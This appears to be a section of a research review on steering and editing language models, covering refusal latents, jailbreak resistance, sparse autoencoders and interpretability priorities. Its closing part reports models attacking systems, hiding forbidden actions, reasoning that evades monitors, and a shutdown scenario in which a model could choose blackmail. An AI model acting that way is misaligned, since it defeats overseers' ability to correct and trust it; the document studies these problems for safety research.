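At 10, the latent raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests by 32 points and refusals of safe ones by 35. The model refused more often but was no better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones. The safety instruction didn't improve this distinction either. ReFAT made Llama 3 8B harder to jailbreak without this rise in refusals of safe requests.

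Against Crescendo, the instruction did slightly better than the latent on average, with almost no loss of general ability. But the average covers only five topics, and results varied widely among them. With the instruction, the attack succeeded 7.8 percent of the time on malware and 96.6 percent on Molotov cocktails. With the latent at 12, the rates were 40.4 and 45.5 percent. The prompt that led the researchers to the latent was also about Molotov cocktails.

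The drop in maths and general knowledge is harder to explain than the extra refusals. The steered model got more benchmark questions wrong, but O'Brien and colleagues found no case where it refused one. On MMLU, it chose answer C far more than any other. Strengthening an unrelated philosophy latent could do even more damage, and led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the damage doesn't seem to be specific to steering for safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards refusal raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 59.8 to 80.0 percent and lowered MMLU from 68.0 to 59.1 percent.

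A likely reason is that the edit holds the latent at a high value on every token, including the tokens of a maths problem, where it would normally be inactive. The hiring edit, which uses a neutral value instead, lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.7 points. Steering only when needed, as FairSteer does, might avoid much of the damage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a separate classifier to decide when to steer.

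### Does finding a concept tell you where to edit it?

Researchers who edit a concept where they found it assume that this is a good place to change it. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption for facts. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", restores the original activation at one layer, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then edited the weights at different layers to change the fact. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layer was best to edit.

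Tracing finds where information about the Eiffel Tower passes through the model, but an edit at a different layer can still change the model's answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so that edit can override what the traced layer contributes.

Similarly, Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that the places where probes could read stereotypes did not always match what changed the model's answers, as did D'Souza. O'Brien and colleagues found that only some of the latents active during a refusal made the model refuse more when strengthened.

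Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two components of a model that both responded to the word "green" and raised the probability of words for green. When the model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing the second component changed its answer to "red", but suppressing the first did not change the answer. The first mostly fed later components related to the colour codes that programmers use. When the model was asked about the code for green, suppressing the first component changed its answer to the code for blue.

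Goel and colleagues then tested whether such connections help to predict which component matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking components, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked it to rank them. They scored each ranking as

score = (rank of the correct component − 1) / (number of components − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when given the texts that activate each component. Its score improved to 0.446 when it was also given the words each component promotes, and to 0.355 when the connections to later components were added. This is a preliminary result from ten groups, but the score of 0.457 is discouraging for anyone who picks latents by reading the passages that activate them, as SHIFT's human judges do.

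Localisation still has some use. It helped Guo and colleagues make edits that better survived retraining, and it gave Arditi and colleagues a set of candidate refusal directions to test. Locating a concept can suggest where to edit, but researchers must still compare the edits themselves.

### Are sparse autoencoders worth the trouble?

*AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. An AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

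score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't do well by forcing the concept into text that no longer makes sense. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple methods.

A low average may partly reflect a poor choice of latents. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and scored each for interpretability and steering. The interpretability score measured how well an AI judge could predict, from a description of a latent, which texts would activate it. The steering score came from AxBench. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that in about 65 percent of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better at steering.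 The correlation was strongest for autoencoders that use very few latents per token and disappeared for those that use many.

They then chose latents by their effect on the output, an approach that Arad and colleagues had already found to improve steering. Their measure starts from the model's k most likely next tokens:

C_k = −(1/k) · Σ log p_j

The method strengthens one latent at a time, recalculates C_k, and keeps the latents that raise or lower C_k the most. Suppose the two likeliest words have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 before a latent is strengthened, and 0.9 and 0.05 after. C₂ rises from 0.80 to 1.55, so this latent strongly affects what the model writes next.

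| | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Latents chosen by Arad and colleagues' measure | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Latents chosen by change in C_k | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing latents by output clearly helps, though the best score is still only a fifth of the maximum. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5 percent over Arad and colleagues' measure, but the scores in the table imply 13 to 41 percent, perhaps because the researchers averaged over individual autoencoders. A bigger problem is that the selection starts from 100 random latents and drops the ones that steer badly, which someone who wants to edit a specific concept such as gender can't do.

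Wang, Hu and colleagues also conclude that interpretability stops mattering once researchers choose effective latents, because the correlation falls to about zero. But this second correlation is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the final steering score. If interpretable and uninterpretable autoencoders improve by similar percentages, the interpretable ones may well still have higher steering scores.

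*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly rebuts AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen used a supervised method to choose and label the latents of their sparse autoencoders, which then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. This shows that the autoencoders' dictionaries contain useful directions. But the supervised method requires labelled examples, and avoiding those is one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders. Anyone who has labelled examples of gender or harmful requests can instead calculate a difference in means in a few minutes.

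*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares autoencoders with a simpler method for detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The team trained classifiers and tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks left out of training. They had expected a classifier that used only a few latents to do better on the new data, because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

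An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect on both the old and the new data. Classifiers using five or more autoencoder latents were almost perfect on the old data but did worse on the new data. A classifier using a single latent also did worse than the probe, even after the team trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations.

The latents did help the DeepMind team discover formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts ending in brackets, that a probe could have relied on. The team thinks it could have found these differences without an autoencoder, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods did as well as autoencoders, both at classification and at finding misleading cues. The DeepMind team gave autoencoder research less priority, citing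 these results and the autoencoders' other known flaws.

Marks, one of SHIFT's designers, objected to part of this reasoning. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well autoencoders capture concepts. He also thinks the task suited interpretability poorly, because the researchers already had labelled examples of exactly what they wanted to detect. Internal methods should have an advantage when such examples are missing, as with the biographies in which every nurse was a woman.

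Another participant in the discussion questioned whether that situation would arise, since a developer with the resources to study a model's internals can usually also collect some biographies of male nurses. This seems right for gender and profession. It is less clear for a model that tells people what they want to hear, because it may be hard to write examples that separate the model's representation of what is true from its representation of what the user believes.

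### Choosing a method

Li and colleagues motivate FairSteer by arguing that prompts are too sensitive to wording, and that fine-tuning is expensive and makes models lose other abilities. The hiring experiments support the claim about prompts. The claim about expense is weaker than it used to be, because activation consistency training needed only about 100 pairs of prompts to protect a model from jailbreaks. Steering can need more data. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) uses 300 examples for each of eight kinds of bias. However, the models fine-tuned to resist jailbreaks did lose more general ability than most models lost from the hiring edit.

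| Method | Access needed | Main cost | How well it carried over in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ordinary use of the model | Testing different wordings | Removed most hiring bias in simple prompts but not in realistic ones, and had mixed effects in medicine |
| Deleting words from the input | Control of the input | Loss of relevant information when the cue isn't a few words | Matched SHIFT on biographies, but can't remove race inferred from a college without removing the college |
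| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a provider's training service | Training data, computing time and some general ability | Resisted new jailbreaks well in some models, but edited knowledge often returned after further training |
| Editing concept directions | The activations or the weights | Two sets of example texts and usually a small loss of ability | Worked on new résumés and college names, but a subspace learned from one prompt format failed in another |
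| Editing SAE latents | The activations and a trained autoencoder | Training the autoencoder and choosing latents | Hardly changed clinical decisions, and made race bias worse when the word order changed |

These results come from different models and tasks, so we can't use them to rank the methods. In a small direct comparison on questions about abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompting and editing latents were about equally precise. But in Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tests, instructions usually worked better than zeroing latents.

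The methods an employer can use often depend on its access to the model. An employer that uses Claude or GPT through a company's interface can change the prompt and the résumé, but not the activations, so most employers would have to ask a provider for the hiring edit. Employers that run an open model themselves can start with simpler methods, such as removing names and trying several instructions, and then check whether applicants from different colleges still get different results. If the results still differ, the direction edit is worth trying.

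### Reading instead of editing

The laboratories that developed many of these tools now focus more on other uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to solving particular safety problems directly.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together, but it now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team's two practical aims are to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

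The first aim has become more urgent because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The misleading explanations in the hiring experiments are a small version of the same problem. Anthropic already uses monitors based on internal activity, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

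The second aim arose from real incidents, including some in which models attacked other people's computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was responding to when it acted, and an edit can help them test an explanation. Goel and colleagues, who work on the same team, examined several components related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was playing an assistant that was about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Only one of the components made the model choose blackmail when strengthened.

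An edit used this way can be much cruder than one that runs in a product. It has to show whether a component affects the behaviour under investigation, but it can make the model worse at maths, because nobody will deploy the edited model.
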